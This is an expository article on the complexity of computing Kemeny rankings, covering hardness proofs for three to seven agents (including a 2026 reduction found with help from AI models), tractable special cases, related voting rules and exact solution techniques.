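In such a profile every arrow has margin 2, so a ranking's Kemeny score is a fixed number plus twice the number of arrows it contradicts. In the example, the fixed number is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and the best rankings contradict one arrow, so they score 8. A graph therefore has a feedback arc set of at most t arrows exactly when some ranking scores at most the fixed number plus 2t in the graph's profile. The profile has at most n(n−1) agents, so building it takes polynomial time, and any fast method for Kemeny's problem would also solve the feedback arc set problem quickly.

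Peters, and Dwork and colleagues, credit the hardness result for Kemeny rankings to Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (1989). The paper's abstract is mainly about a different rule, suggested by Lewis Carroll, but it also proposes a class of "impracticality theorems", according to which any fair voting scheme must sometimes need excessive computation to determine a winner.

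Deciding whether some ranking scores at most a given number is also in NP, because a computer can quickly add up the score of a proposed ranking. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is called *NP-complete*.

### Four agents are enough

McGarvey's construction can need 9,900 agents for 100 alternatives, far more than the few search engines that a meta-search engine combines. The problem may become easy when the number of agents, k, is small.

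A Kemeny ranking is easy to compute with two agents. On each pair, the agents either agree or split 1 to 1, so neither agent's ranking contradicts a majority, and both are Kemeny rankings.

Hardness is difficult to prove for a larger fixed k because a few agents cannot produce every majority graph. With 19 alternatives, there are about 3.0 × 10⁵¹ tournaments but only about 1.8 × 10⁵¹ ways for three agents to rank the alternatives, so some tournaments cannot come from three agents. The same counting argument works for every fixed k once n is large enough. Later constructions need far fewer agents than McGarvey's, but the number must still grow roughly as n / log n.

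Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting with a Constant Number of Voters*, used a computer to look for the exact limits on which tournaments a few agents can produce. Three agents can produce every tournament on up to seven alternatives, and all but 96 of the 6,880 tournaments on eight. Five agents can produce every tournament on up to ten alternatives. A counting argument shows that there is a tournament on 41 alternatives that five agents cannot produce, but the smallest specific example that Bachmeier and colleagues could identify has more than 600 million alternatives.

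A hardness proof for a fixed k therefore has to start from graphs that k agents can produce and on which the problem is still hard. Dwork and colleagues found such graphs for k = 4. They split every arrow in two by putting a new alternative in the middle, so that a → b becomes a → ab → b. Any loop that used the old arrow now uses both halves, and removing either half breaks it. The smallest feedback arc set is the same size as before, so the problem remains NP-hard.

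Four agents can produce any graph of this kind. Splitting the loop A → B → C → A gives six alternatives, and these rankings produce the six arrows:

| Agent | Ranking | What the pair of agents agrees on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ab B bc C ca | A over ab, B over bc, C over ca |
| 2 | C ca B bc A ab | |
| 3 | ca A ab B bc C | ca over A, ab over B, bc over C |
| 4 | bc C ab B ca A | |

Agents 1 and 2 agree only on the first halves of the arrows and cancel out on every other pair. Agents 3 and 4 agree only on the second halves. This works for any number of arrows because two agents can produce any set of *stars* that have no alternative in common. A star is an alternative, its centre, together with one or more arrows that all leave it or all enter it. Both agents rank each star as a group, with the centre ahead of or behind the other alternatives as the arrows require, but they list the groups,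 and the alternatives around each centre, in opposite orders. McGarvey's two agents produce the simplest star, which has one arrow. After the splitting, the first halves form separate stars, and so do the second halves.

The 2001 proof needed small repairs. In the printed version, agents 3 and 4 rank each original alternative above the midpoints that should precede it, and the formula for the target score leaves out some pairs. Therese Biedl, Franz Brandenburg and Xiaotie Deng published a corrected proof in 2009. Hardness for four agents implies hardness for every larger even number of agents, because adding two agents with opposite rankings doesn't change any margin.

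### Why odd numbers took longer

The four-agent proof relies on ties to produce pairs with no arrow between them. With an odd number of agents, no pair can tie, so the majority graph is always a tournament.

Adding a fifth agent to the four breaks every tie, and after the splitting, a graph with n alternatives has far more ties than arrows. Each broken tie has a margin of only 1, but together they can outweigh the arrows that encode the hard problem. If the number of agents may grow, one can repeat the original agents so many times that the extra one has little effect, but this is impossible when the number is fixed.

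So computer scientists first had to find out whether the feedback arc set problem is still hard on tournaments. Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen conjectured in 1992 that it is. In 2005 Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman came close to a proof with a reduction that uses random choices. It replaces each alternative with many copies and points the missing arrows at random. Any ranking contradicts about half of the random arrows, so the difference between good and bad rankings comes from the original arrows. Alon's *Ranking tournaments* proved the conjecture in 2006 by replacing the random choices with fixed ones. Charbit and colleagues also proved it, by removing the random choices from a simpler reduction.

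Conitzer (2006), in *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates*, gave a hardness proof that uses no randomness. The proof concerns Slater's rule, which minimises the number of contradicted majorities and ignores their margins. Slater's rule therefore coincides with Kemeny's when all margins are equal. Conitzer's reduction starts from MAX SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies at least a given number of clauses such as "x or not y". The tournament has one alternative for each clause and six blocks of alternatives for each variable. The six blocks form a *gadget*, a small structure that encodes the choice of true or false for that variable. The arrows between a clause and a variable's gadget depend on whether the variable occurs in the clause and, if so, whether "not" precedes it.

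Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven agents can produce a slight variant of Conitzer's tournaments, down from 13 in an earlier version of their work. One agent ranks all the variable gadgets in order and then all the clauses, which gets many of the arrows right. Three pairs of agents correct the rest. On each arrow they correct, the first agent contributes −1 and the pairs together contribute +2, so the arrow has margin 1, like all the others. The proof keeps the stars separate by using only formulas in which each variable occurs once in a three-literal clause and twice in two-literal clauses, negated in one of those two and not in the other. *Kemeny is NP-hard for 7 Voters* (Peters, 2016) lists all seven rankings.

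The cases of three and five agents remained open. Obtaining Conitzer's tournaments from fewer rankings did not look promising, because Peters gives an example with only four clauses whose tournament cannot come from three agents. A hardness proof therefore needed new tournaments.

### Three agents

Peters's 2026 proof starts from MAX CUT, which has been known to be NP-complete since the 1970s. The input is a number c and a graph whose vertices are joined by undirected edges. The problem is to decide whether the vertices can be divided into a left group and a right group so that at least c edges are *cut*, meaning that their two ends are in different groups. For example, no division of a triangle cuts all three edges.

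The idea is to build a tournament in which the order of certain alternatives shows which group each vertex is in, and every cut edge lowers the score by the same amount.

**The vertex gadget.** The vertices are numbered from 1 to g. Each one gets six blocks, U, V, W, X, Y and Z, with M = 1000(g + 1)⁴ alternatives in each block. All members of a block have the same arrows to everything outside it. They can therefore always be ranked consecutively, because moving them all to the position of whichever member fits best never raises the score. The arrows between the blocks follow alphabetical order, except that X beats U, Y beats V, and Z beats W.

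No order agrees with all these arrows, and exactly two orders contradict as few as possible:

| Group of the vertex | Order of its blocks | Contradicted arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Left | U V W X Y Z | X → U, Y → V, Z → W |
| Right | X U Y V Z W | V → X, W → X, W → Y |

Every order contradicts at least three arrows. No two of the loops X → U → V → X, Y → V → W → Y and Z → W → X → Z share an arrow, and every order contradicts at least one arrow in each. The same is true of the loops X → U → W → X, Y → V → X → Y and Z → W → Y → Z. An order with only three contradictions must therefore contradict exactly one arrow in each of the six loops, so each contradicted arrow must belong to two loops. The only arrows that do are X → U, W → X, Z → W, W → Y, Y → V and V → X. When they are written in a ring in this order, any two neighbours share a loop, so they cannot both be contradicted. The three contradicted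 arrows must therefore be every other one in the ring, and there are only two ways to choose them.

Contradicting an arrow between two blocks puts M² pairs in the wrong order. A fourth contradiction in any gadget would add more wrong pairs than the rest of the construction could avoid. Every block of a lower-numbered gadget beats every block of a higher-numbered one, so the gadgets stay in numerical order for the same reason. A best ranking therefore assigns each vertex to the left or the right.

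**The edge alternatives.** Each edge gets two single alternatives, λ and ρ. Say that the edge joins vertices i and j, where i is the smaller number, and that h is the vertex halfway between them. (Peters first renumbers the vertices as 6, 12, 18 and so on and fills the gaps with vertices that have no edges, so that h is always a whole number and at least three steps from either end.) The arrows are as follows:

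| Gadget | Blocks that beat λ | Blocks that beat ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Before i | all | all |
| i | U | U, V, Y, Z |
| Between i and h | none | none |
| h | V, X, Z | V, X, Z |
| Between h and j | all | all |
| j | U, V, W, X, Y | W, X |
| After j | none | none |

Moving λ later in the ranking lowers its cost until it reaches gadget i. From there to the halfway point the cost rises, and from the halfway point to gadget j it falls again by the same amount. So the best place for λ is inside gadget i or gadget j, and comparisons with all the other gadgets cost the same, (3(j − i) + 2)M, in both places. The same holds for ρ, at (3(j − i) − 1)M. Which of the two gadgets is better depends only on the order of the blocks inside them:

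| | Inside a gadget in left order | Inside a gadget in right order |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of λ | 0 | M |
| Lowest cost of ρ | 2M | M |

For example, U is the only block that beats λ in gadget i. In the left order, U comes first, so λ can go directly after it without contradicting any preference. In the right order, X comes before U, so λ must go either after X, which λ beats, or before U, which beats λ. Either mistake adds a penalty of M.

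λ can go into the gadget of either end, so it contributes 0 to the total if at least one end is on the left. Likewise, ρ contributes M if at least one end is on the right, and 2M otherwise.

| Ends of the edge | λ | ρ | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One left, one right | 0 | M | M |
| Both left | 0 | 2M | 2M |
| Both right | M | M | 2M |

An edge therefore costs M less when it is cut. The pairs formed by two edge alternatives remain, but there are fewer than g⁴ of them, which is less than M, so they cannot hide the saving from even one cut edge. The result is that some ranking contradicts at most

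3gM² + (6(j − i) + 3)M for each edge − cM + g⁴

majorities exactly when some division cuts at least c edges. A fast method for finding a Kemeny ranking would also solve MAX CUT.

**The three rankings.** It remains to show that three agents can produce this tournament:

| Agent | Order of the gadgets | Blocks in each gadget | Where λ and ρ go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to g | U Y Z V W X | In gadget i: U λ Y Z V ρ W X |
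| 2 | g to 1 | V X Z U W Y | In gadget h: V X Z λ ρ U W Y |
| 3 | 1 to g | W X Y U V Z | In gadget j: W X ρ Y U V λ Z |

Agents 1 and 3 agree on the order of the gadgets and outvote agent 2. Within a gadget, the agents split 2 to 1 in the required direction on every pair of blocks. For example, agents 1 and 3 put Y above V, and agent 2 does not.

Each agent places λ and ρ inside a different gadget, and that agent alone decides how they compare with the blocks there. In gadget i, agent 2 ranks both above all six blocks and agent 3 ranks both below, so these two cancel and agent 1 decides. Agent 1 ranks only U above λ, and only U, Y, Z and V above ρ, as the construction requires. In gadget h, agents 1 and 3 cancel and agent 2 decides, and in gadget j, agent 3 decides. In any other gadget, two of the agents agree, giving the majority the construction requires.

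Agent 3 also reverses the members of every block, so pairs within a block split 2 to 1 as well. No two edge alternatives appear in the same order in all three rankings either. If agents 1 and 3 both put an alternative of one edge above an alternative of another, the first edge has the lower halfway point, and agent 2, who lists the gadgets backwards, puts the first alternative below the second. Every margin in the tournament is therefore 1, as the cost calculation assumed.

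Adding pairs of agents with opposite rankings extends the hardness result for three agents to every larger odd number. Together with the proof for even numbers, this settles the question that Dwork and colleagues left open. Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy for one or two agents and NP-hard for any fixed number of three or more.

### How the three-agent proof came about

AI models found this reduction. Peters had for some time been asking language models to prove hardness for five agents, with little success. In July 2026 he gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode in which the model can split work among many copies of itself. The prompt included the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues. It also included a warning not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five agents, as earlier attempts had, because Peters considered this a dead end. After working alone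 for about 6 hours and 45 minutes, the model produced a correct reduction for five agents. It was complicated, with 26 alternatives in each vertex gadget and extra "wall" gadgets to keep the output in order.

Peters then had GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 simplify it over many rounds. Claude made little progress on the three-agent case but left notes and scripts. Starting from these and the five-agent reduction, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a reduction for three agents in about four hours.

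Further simplification produced the version above. Peters contributed the idea of spacing out the vertices, which permits a smaller gadget and fewer cases. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, helped design the six-block gadget. Peters wrote the paper himself because, in his view, current models "are really very bad at explaining their thinking to humans". He also used Claude models to formalise the proof that the reduction is correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

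Madarasi proved the same result independently, with a manuscript that was nearly complete when Peters's appeared. His proof also starts from MAX CUT and uses six blocks for each vertex, but the score records the cut differently. He considers only graphs in which every vertex has four edges. If S is one of the two groups, then

number of cut edges = 4 × (vertices in S) − 2 × (edges with both ends in S),

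because the vertices in S have four edge ends each, and an edge inside S uses up two of them without being cut. The score therefore has to go down for every vertex in S and up for every edge inside S.

Madarasi's gadget has two orders with the lowest Kemeny score, each of which contradicts two arrows between blocks. He enlarges one of the six blocks from M to M + 2 alternatives. Only the first order contradicts an arrow of the larger block, so the second order, which marks membership in S, now has a score 2M lower. Each edge has a single alternative, which adds M more to the score if both ends of the edge are in S. Together, these two effects lower the score by M/2 for each cut edge. The edge alternatives can also add small amounts to the score, but M is large enough that these always total less than the reduction from one more cut edge.

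Madarasi's construction produces 61,460 alternatives for the graph with five vertices in which every two are joined, while Peters's produces about 166 billion, largely because Peters spaces out the vertices and chooses an M much larger than necessary. The best division of this graph cuts six of the ten edges and is easy to find by hand. The proof requires only that the number of alternatives grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the graph. Three rankings from search engines or robots would look nothing like these profiles, so they may well be among the easy inputs.

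## Which versions of the problem are hard and which are easy

The hardness proofs for three or more agents show that no fast method works on every profile unless P equals NP. Many profiles are still easy. Majority cycles cause most of the difficulty, so the easy profiles are mainly those where cycles cannot occur or do not matter.

### Profiles without cycles

If the majority graph has no cycle, some ranking agrees with every majority. Its score is the fixed part, the sum of the minority sizes, and no ranking can score less. An algorithm can find it by counting the agents' preferences on every pair, then repeatedly taking an alternative that no other remaining one beats. This takes roughly k·n² steps, or about ten million for ten agents and a thousand alternatives.

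Two agents never produce a cycle. The Kemeny rankings are then exactly those that keep every order both agents agree on, as Madarasi notes, since each disagreement adds one point to the score whichever order is chosen. For example, A B C D and B C D A agree on the order of B, C and D and disagree only about where A goes. A can therefore go anywhere, and A B C D, B A C D, B C A D and B C D A all have the lowest score, 3. The problem is easy here partly because the rule does not settle any of the agents' disagreements.

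Cycles are also impossible when preferences are *single-peaked*, a condition that Duncan Black studied in the 1940s. The alternatives lie on a line, and each agent has a favourite. On either side of that favourite, the agent likes alternatives less the farther away they are. For example, if the alternatives are departure times, a robot that wants to leave at 9 prefers 10 to 11 and 8 to 7, but it may rank 8 and 10 either way.

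Of any three alternatives on the line, no agent ranks the middle one last. Suppose that y lies between x and z and that a majority prefers x to y. Everyone in that majority must rank z last, so they all prefer x to z. Therefore z cannot beat x, which rules out the loop in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The same argument with x and z exchanged rules out the opposite loop.

With an odd number of agents, this also rules out longer loops. Suppose a shortest loop starts a → b → c and has more than three alternatives. The graph must have an arrow between a and c. If it points from c to a, then a, b and c form a shorter loop. If it points from a to c, skipping b gives a shorter loop. Both cases contradict the assumption that the loop was a shortest one. With an even number of agents, ties complicate the argument slightly, but there are still no loops.

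In the seven-ranking profile, each of A, B and C comes last of the three for some agents, so no line fits these rankings.

Preferences in two dimensions lack this protection. Suppose that agents and alternatives are points on a map and each agent ranks the alternatives by distance. If three alternatives are the corners of a triangle, agents can be placed to give any of the six possible rankings, so Condorcet's paradox can occur again. Peters notes that Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová proved in 2022 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even for these two-dimensional preferences.

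### The two-thirds threshold

A profile is also easy when its majorities are large enough. If more than two thirds of the agents agree on the order of each pair, the majority preferences form a ranking, which is the only Kemeny ranking.

The consensus ranking is easy to find when more than two thirds of the agents agree on the order of every pair. In a loop of majorities, as in Condorcet's paradox, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each agent can agree with at most two of these three results, so the three majorities cannot all exceed two thirds. This rules out loops of three, and since no pair ties, it also rules out longer ones. The majorities therefore put all the options in a single order. Any other ranking contradicts at least one majority, so it has more total disagreements with the agents' rankings.

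Madarasi proved that two thirds is the exact limit. In his hard three-agent profiles, every pair splits 2 to 1, so the problem is already hard when every majority is exactly two thirds. For larger numbers of agents, he copies each of the three rankings equally often and adds pairs of opposite rankings. One copy of each and two opposite pairs, for instance, make seven agents who split 4 to 3 on every pair. Three copies of each make nine agents who split 6 to 3. Four agents need a separate construction. The limits for small groups are:

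| Number of agents | Always easy if every majority is at least | Hard if majorities may be as small as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 2 to 2 (a tie) |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
| 6 | 5 to 1 | 4 to 2 |
| 7 | 5 to 2 | 4 to 3 |
| 8 | 6 to 2 | 5 to 3 |
| 9 | 7 to 2 | 6 to 3 |

With four agents, the problem is easy whenever no pair of alternatives ties, because every pair then has a majority of at least 3 to 1, which is above two thirds. Madarasi shows that four is the only group size of three or more for which excluding ties makes the problem easy.

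Once the rankings are known, the threshold is not much use, because checking for a cycle is just as quick and also identifies the easy profiles below the threshold. The threshold is useful before anyone has seen the rankings, for working out how much agreement is enough to make the problem easy.

Often only some of the pairs have large majorities. Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier prove in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation* that if at least three quarters of the agents agree on the order of every pair that includes some alternative x, then every Kemeny ranking follows the majority on all of those pairs. If three quarters rank a above x and three quarters rank x above b, then at least half rank a above b. So no alternative that loses to x can have a majority over one that beats x, and the problem splits at x into two smaller ones.

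They also show that no share below three quarters is enough. The seven-ranking profile gives an example if we replace A with four near-copies, A₁ to A₄, which every agent ranks next to each other and in that order. At least five of the seven agents, or 71 percent, then agree on the order of every pair that includes B. But C beats each of the four copies by 4 to 3. Ranking C below all of them contradicts four majorities with a total margin of 4, whereas ranking C above B contradicts only one, with a margin of 3. The only Kemeny ranking is therefore C A₁ A₂ A₃ A₄ B D, which puts C above B although B beats C by 5 to 2. Splitting plan A into near-copies also moves it out of first place.

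### Coarser rankings and quotas

Some groups need only a shortlist. Zwicker's *Cycles and Intractability in Social Choice Theory* analyses a version of Kemeny's rule in which the agents' rankings, the output or both sort the alternatives into a few levels. An output's score is the sum of the margins of a over b for all pairs in which it puts a on a higher level than b. The margin is negative if b beats a. The rule picks the output with the highest score.

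This is easy with two output levels. An alternative's net score is the sum of its margins over all the others. The net scores of the alternatives on the top level add up to the score of the output, because the margins between those alternatives cancel. So the top level should contain every alternative with a positive net score. In the seven-ranking profile, the net scores are 5 for A, 7 for B, 5 for C and −17 for D, so A, B and C go on top, and the cycle has no effect. If the shortlist must have a fixed length, it should contain the alternatives with the highest net scores, which are also those with the most Borda points.

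The problem is also easy if each agent only approves or rejects each alternative. The margin of a over b is then a's approvals minus b's approvals, so sorting by number of approvals agrees with every pairwise majority. Zwicker proves that the problem becomes NP-hard once both the agents' rankings and the output have three levels.

Conditions on the output can make an easy problem hard. For example, a hiring panel might have to include candidates from several departments among its top ten. Ando and Yokoi (2026), in *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints*, study conditions that require the top-ranked groups to belong to a *matroid*, a family of permitted sets with two properties. Removing members from a permitted set leaves a permitted set, and if one permitted set is larger than another, some member of the larger set can be added to the smaller one to form another permitted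 set. Quotas such as "at most two from each department" have this form.

With a single input ranking, the closest ranking that meets the condition is easy to find. An algorithm can go down the input and take each alternative that the quotas still allow, until the top group is full. For example, if the input is A B C D and the top two must include one of A and B and one of C and D, the algorithm takes A, skips B and takes C, which gives A C B D, at distance 1. This works because the distance depends only on the sum of the chosen alternatives' places in the input, so each alternative can be considered separately.

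Ando and Yokoi prove that the problem is NP-hard with two input rankings, even though either input would be a Kemeny ranking if there were no quotas. The quotas may exclude both inputs, and considering alternatives separately no longer works. The total disagreement with the input rankings also depends on how many pairs inside the top group the two agents agree on, so adding one alternative to the group changes the effect of adding another.

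### Checking an answer and naming a winner

Computing a ranking's score is quick, but confirming that it is a Kemeny ranking also requires knowing that no other ranking scores lower. Comparing each alternative with the next, as one would to check that a list of numbers is sorted, is not enough. In the ranking B C A D, each alternative beats the next one by majority, yet its score is 12 and A B C D scores 10.

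Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, proved that checking whether a ranking is optimal is coNP-complete, as Olivier Hudry had conjectured in 2013. The class *coNP* contains the yes-or-no problems where every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Checking optimality belongs to this class because another ranking with a lower score is evidence for "no". Being coNP-complete means that it is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

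The proof starts from vertex covers. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and deciding whether a given cover is as small as possible is coNP-complete. A construction by Richard Karp turns each vertex v into two alternatives with an arrow v → v′, and each edge between v and w into the arrows v′ → w and w′ → v. Each edge then gives a loop v → v′ → w → w′ → v. Removing the arrow v → v′ breaks every loop through v, so removing these arrows for all vertices in a cover leaves no loops. A smallest cover gives a smallest feedback arc set. McGarvey's construction then turns the graph into a profile, and a ranking that follows the remaining arrows is a Kemeny ranking exactly when the cover is smallest.

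Optimal rankings therefore cannot always have a short, quickly checkable proof of optimality unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Particular profiles may still have such a proof. For instance, the cycle in the seven-ranking profile shows that no ranking scores below 10.

Deciding whether an alternative comes first in some Kemeny ranking is probably harder than either of these problems, because neither a yes nor a no has obvious evidence. For example, a ranking with A first and a score of 10 proves that A is a winner only if no ranking scores below 10. A ranking with B first and a score of 12 proves that A is not a winner only if every ranking with A first scores more than 12.

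If a machine could instantly answer any question in NP, we could use it to find out whether A is a winner. In the seven-ranking profile, all scores lie between 0 and 42. For each number t in that range, we would ask whether some ranking scores at most t, and whether some ranking with A first scores at most t. A is a winner exactly when the lowest t that gets a yes is the same for both questions. We can ask all these questions at once, because none depends on the answer to another. The problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with one such batch of questions form a class called *parallel access to NP*.

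Lampis (2021) explains in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* that a few questions asked in turn are just as powerful. Six questions, each halving the range, find the lowest score among the 43 possible values, and a seventh determines whether a ranking with A first reaches it.

Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved that the Kemeny winner problem is complete for this class. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* describes their reduction as starting from a feedback arc set problem. Madarasi shows that the result holds even for three agents, and also for deciding whether one alternative comes above another in some Kemeny ranking, or in all of them. His reduction takes two graphs and compares their largest *independent sets*, which are sets of vertices with no edges between them. A given alternative comes first exactly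 when the first graph's largest independent set is bigger than the second's. The reduction suits this class because the answer depends on comparing two optimal values.

In practice, the winner problem takes only slightly more work than finding a Kemeny ranking, because a program that finds the lowest score can run again with A fixed in first place.

### Other rules

Changing the rule is another way to avoid the difficulty. The table adds *Copeland's rule*, which sorts the alternatives by how many others each one beats.

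| Rule | Difficulty | Result on the seven-ranking profile |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | easy | B, then A and C tied, then D |
| Copeland | easy | A, B and C tied, then D |
| Footrule | easy | A B C D |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | easy | B C A D |
| Kemeny | hard from three agents | A B C D |
| Slater | hard from three agents | A B C D, B C A D and C A B D tied |
| Squared Kemeny | hard from three agents | B C A D |
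| Minimax | hard from three agents | B C A D |
| Dodgson | hard, but easy for any fixed number of agents | A wins |
| Young | hard, but easy for any fixed number of agents | A wins |

Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one with neutrality, reinforcement and the Condorcet property, so unless P equals NP, any rule that can be computed in polynomial time on every profile must lack at least one of these. Borda and Copeland both lack the Condorcet property. Copeland's three-way tie, for example, allows the ranking C B A D, which puts C immediately above B although B beats C.

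Slater's rule ignores the margins but is no easier to compute, because all margins equal 1 in the hard three-agent profiles, so it gives the same rankings as Kemeny's rule there. Lampis had earlier proved that, with seven agents, the Slater winner problem is complete for parallel access to NP.

Squared Kemeny and the minimax rule inherit their hardness from Kemeny's rule. Madarasi's proof refines a construction by Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng, which is simple enough to give in full. Take three rankings r₁, r₂ and r₃ whose lowest Kemeny score is K, and make three copies of the alternatives. Three new agents all rank the first copy above the second and the second above the third, but they order each copy differently:

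| Agent | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
| 2 | r₂ | r₃ | r₁ |
| 3 | r₃ | r₁ | r₂ |

Within each copy, the three agents have the original three rankings, so every output has a total distance of at least 3K from the agents. An output that puts the copies in order and uses a Kemeny ranking within each is at distance exactly K from every agent. It therefore minimizes both the largest distance, which is K, and the sum of squared distances, which is 3K². A fast method for either rule would compute K, which is the answer to Kemeny's problem.

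The two-thirds threshold does not carry over to squared Kemeny or the minimax rule, because their outputs do not depend only on the majorities. If four agents rank A B C and one ranks C B A, every majority is 4 to 1. Squared Kemeny returns a tie between B A C and A C B, which each have a sum of squared distances of 8, compared with 9 for A B C. The minimax rule does not choose A B C either, because it is at distance 3 from the fifth agent, while some other rankings are within distance 2 of every agent.

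Dodgson's rule, which Lewis Carroll proposed in 1876, picks only a winner. For each alternative, it counts the fewest swaps of neighbours in the agents' rankings that would make it a Condorcet winner, and the alternative with the lowest count wins. In the seven-ranking profile, A needs one swap, because one agent with C A B D can move A above C. B and C need two each, and D needs ten. Young's rule of 1977 instead counts the fewest agents who would have to leave. A needs the two agents with B C D A to leave, and B and C need four departures each. D can never become a Condorcet winner this way because all seven agents rank B higher.

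Deciding whether an alternative wins under Dodgson's rule or Young's rule is complete for parallel access to NP. *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe) proves this for Dodgson's rule, and *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* (Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel) proves it for Young's. Unlike the problem for Kemeny's rule, both problems are solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. For Dodgson's rule, one can try every combination of how far to raise an alternative in each ranking, which gives at most n³ combinations for three agents and n alternatives. For Young's rule, one can try every subset of the agents, which gives eight subsets for three agents.

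Under Young's rule, too, finding the winner can be easier than computing an alternative's score, the number of agents who would have to leave for it to win. If agents only approve or reject each alternative, the one with the most approvals beats or ties every other, so the winner is easy to find. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) shows that computing the score of a given alternative is still NP-complete in this case.

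## Computing an exact Kemeny ranking

Although Kemeny's problem is NP-hard, current programs often find exact Kemeny rankings of several hundred alternatives in seconds. They first settle as much of the order as they can with fast rules that are always correct, and they spend exponential time only on the rest. Every step uses only the pairwise counts w(a,b), so a program can read the rankings once, store the counts and discard the rankings.

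### Splitting the list into blocks

The first step is to apply the extended Condorcet criterion, because it takes almost no computation. If every alternative in a block beats every alternative outside it, the criterion puts that block on top. A program can then solve each block separately and join the resulting rankings in order. In the seven-ranking profile, this puts D last and leaves only A, B and C to order.

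Ranking blocks of alternatives separately takes far fewer steps when the number of steps grows exponentially. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps for n alternatives needs about a trillion steps for 40 alternatives, but only about two million in total for two blocks of 20.

To find the blocks, a program counts how many others each alternative beats. A member of a higher block always has more wins than a member of a lower one, since it beats everything in the lower block and below it. So the program sorts the alternatives by wins, groups those with equal wins, and merges neighbouring groups wherever some member of the upper group fails to beat some member of the lower one. This takes about n² steps. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation problem*, credit the procedure to Akbari and Escobedo (2023). In the example, A,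 B and C have two wins each and D has none, so the groups are already the blocks.

The three-quarters rule of Betzler and colleagues also splits a problem, but no alternative in the seven-ranking profile has large enough majorities for it. They prove that once the Condorcet criterion has split a problem as far as it can, the three-quarters rule cannot split it further. They used the rule because their own search for blocks was slow, and quick rules shortened the lists before that search ran. In their tests on web searches, even simply removing a Condorcet winner and starting again usually achieved more than the three-quarters rule.

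How much splitting helps depends on the profile. For the query "rock climbing", Betzler and colleagues had 102 pages that four search engines all returned, and their rules determined the position of every page. For "telecommuting", with 131 pages, the rules settled the top 9 and bottom 13 positions but left a block of 109 pages unordered in between. The top 9 are still useful to someone who reads only the first few results.

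### Fixing the order of single pairs

Splitting works only when a whole block of alternatives wins all its comparisons. Often the order of one pair is certain even when the order of the alternatives around it is not. In 2020 Milosz and Hamel proved the *Major Order Theorem*, which gives a test for such pairs, and Phung and Hamel strengthened it.

Suppose that x beats y by majority, but some ranking puts y above x, with a set Z of other alternatives between them. Moving y to just below x lowers the Kemeny score by the margin of x over y, but raises it by the sum of y's margins over the members of Z. Moving x to just above y lowers the score by the same amount, but raises it by the sum of the margins that members of Z have over x. If, for every possible Z, at least one of these moves lowers the score overall, no Kemeny ranking can have y above x.

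Write δ(a,b) for w(a,b) − w(b,a), which is negative when b beats a. The test says that x is above y in every Kemeny ranking if, for some number α between 0 and 1,

δ(x,y) > sum over z of max(0, α·δ(y,z) + (1 − α)·δ(z,x)).

The sum runs over the set Z of alternatives that might still lie between y and x. The proof averages the gains from the two moves, with weight α on moving y down. This average is δ(x,y) minus the sum of α·δ(y,z) + (1 − α)·δ(z,x) over Z. The condition makes it positive, so at least one of the moves lowers the score. Milosz and Hamel's theorem is the case α = 1/2, and Phung and Hamel improve on it by looking for the best α for each pair.

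With D gone, only C can come between A and B. Since δ(B,C) = 3 and δ(C,A) = 1, α = 0 gives a sum of 1, which is less than the margin of 3 for A over B. A is therefore above B in every Kemeny ranking. Only A can come between B and C, and α = 1 again gives a sum of 1, less than the margin of 3, so B is above C. The test fails for C and A, where the margin is 1 and the sum is 3. But A is above B and B is above C, so A must be above C even though a majority prefers C to A, and the whole profile is solved.

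Each time the test fixes the order of a pair, some alternatives drop out of the sums for other pairs, so a program repeats the test until nothing changes. The order of the steps also matters. If D were still in the list, the version with α = 1/2 would fail for A and B on the first pass, because D would raise the sum by 2, to 4.

When the two sides are exactly equal, some Kemeny ranking has x above y, but accepting all such pairs together can be a mistake. In Condorcet's paradox with the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B, the two sides are equal for all three majorities, and accepting all three gives a loop. Phung and Hamel choose a set S of alternatives and accept only the equalities in which x belongs to S and y does not. They prove that some Kemeny ranking satisfies all of these at once. In this example, with S = {A}, the program accepts only A above B. The program may lose some of the tied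 Kemeny rankings, but it always keeps at least one.

A last rule applies to a pair x and y when only a few alternatives could come between them. Any consecutive stretch of a Kemeny ranking is itself a Kemeny ranking of the alternatives in it. So y cannot be above x in the full Kemeny ranking if, for every subset of those few alternatives, no Kemeny ranking of x, y and the subset puts y first. With eight such alternatives, checking this requires solving 256 problems of at most ten alternatives each.

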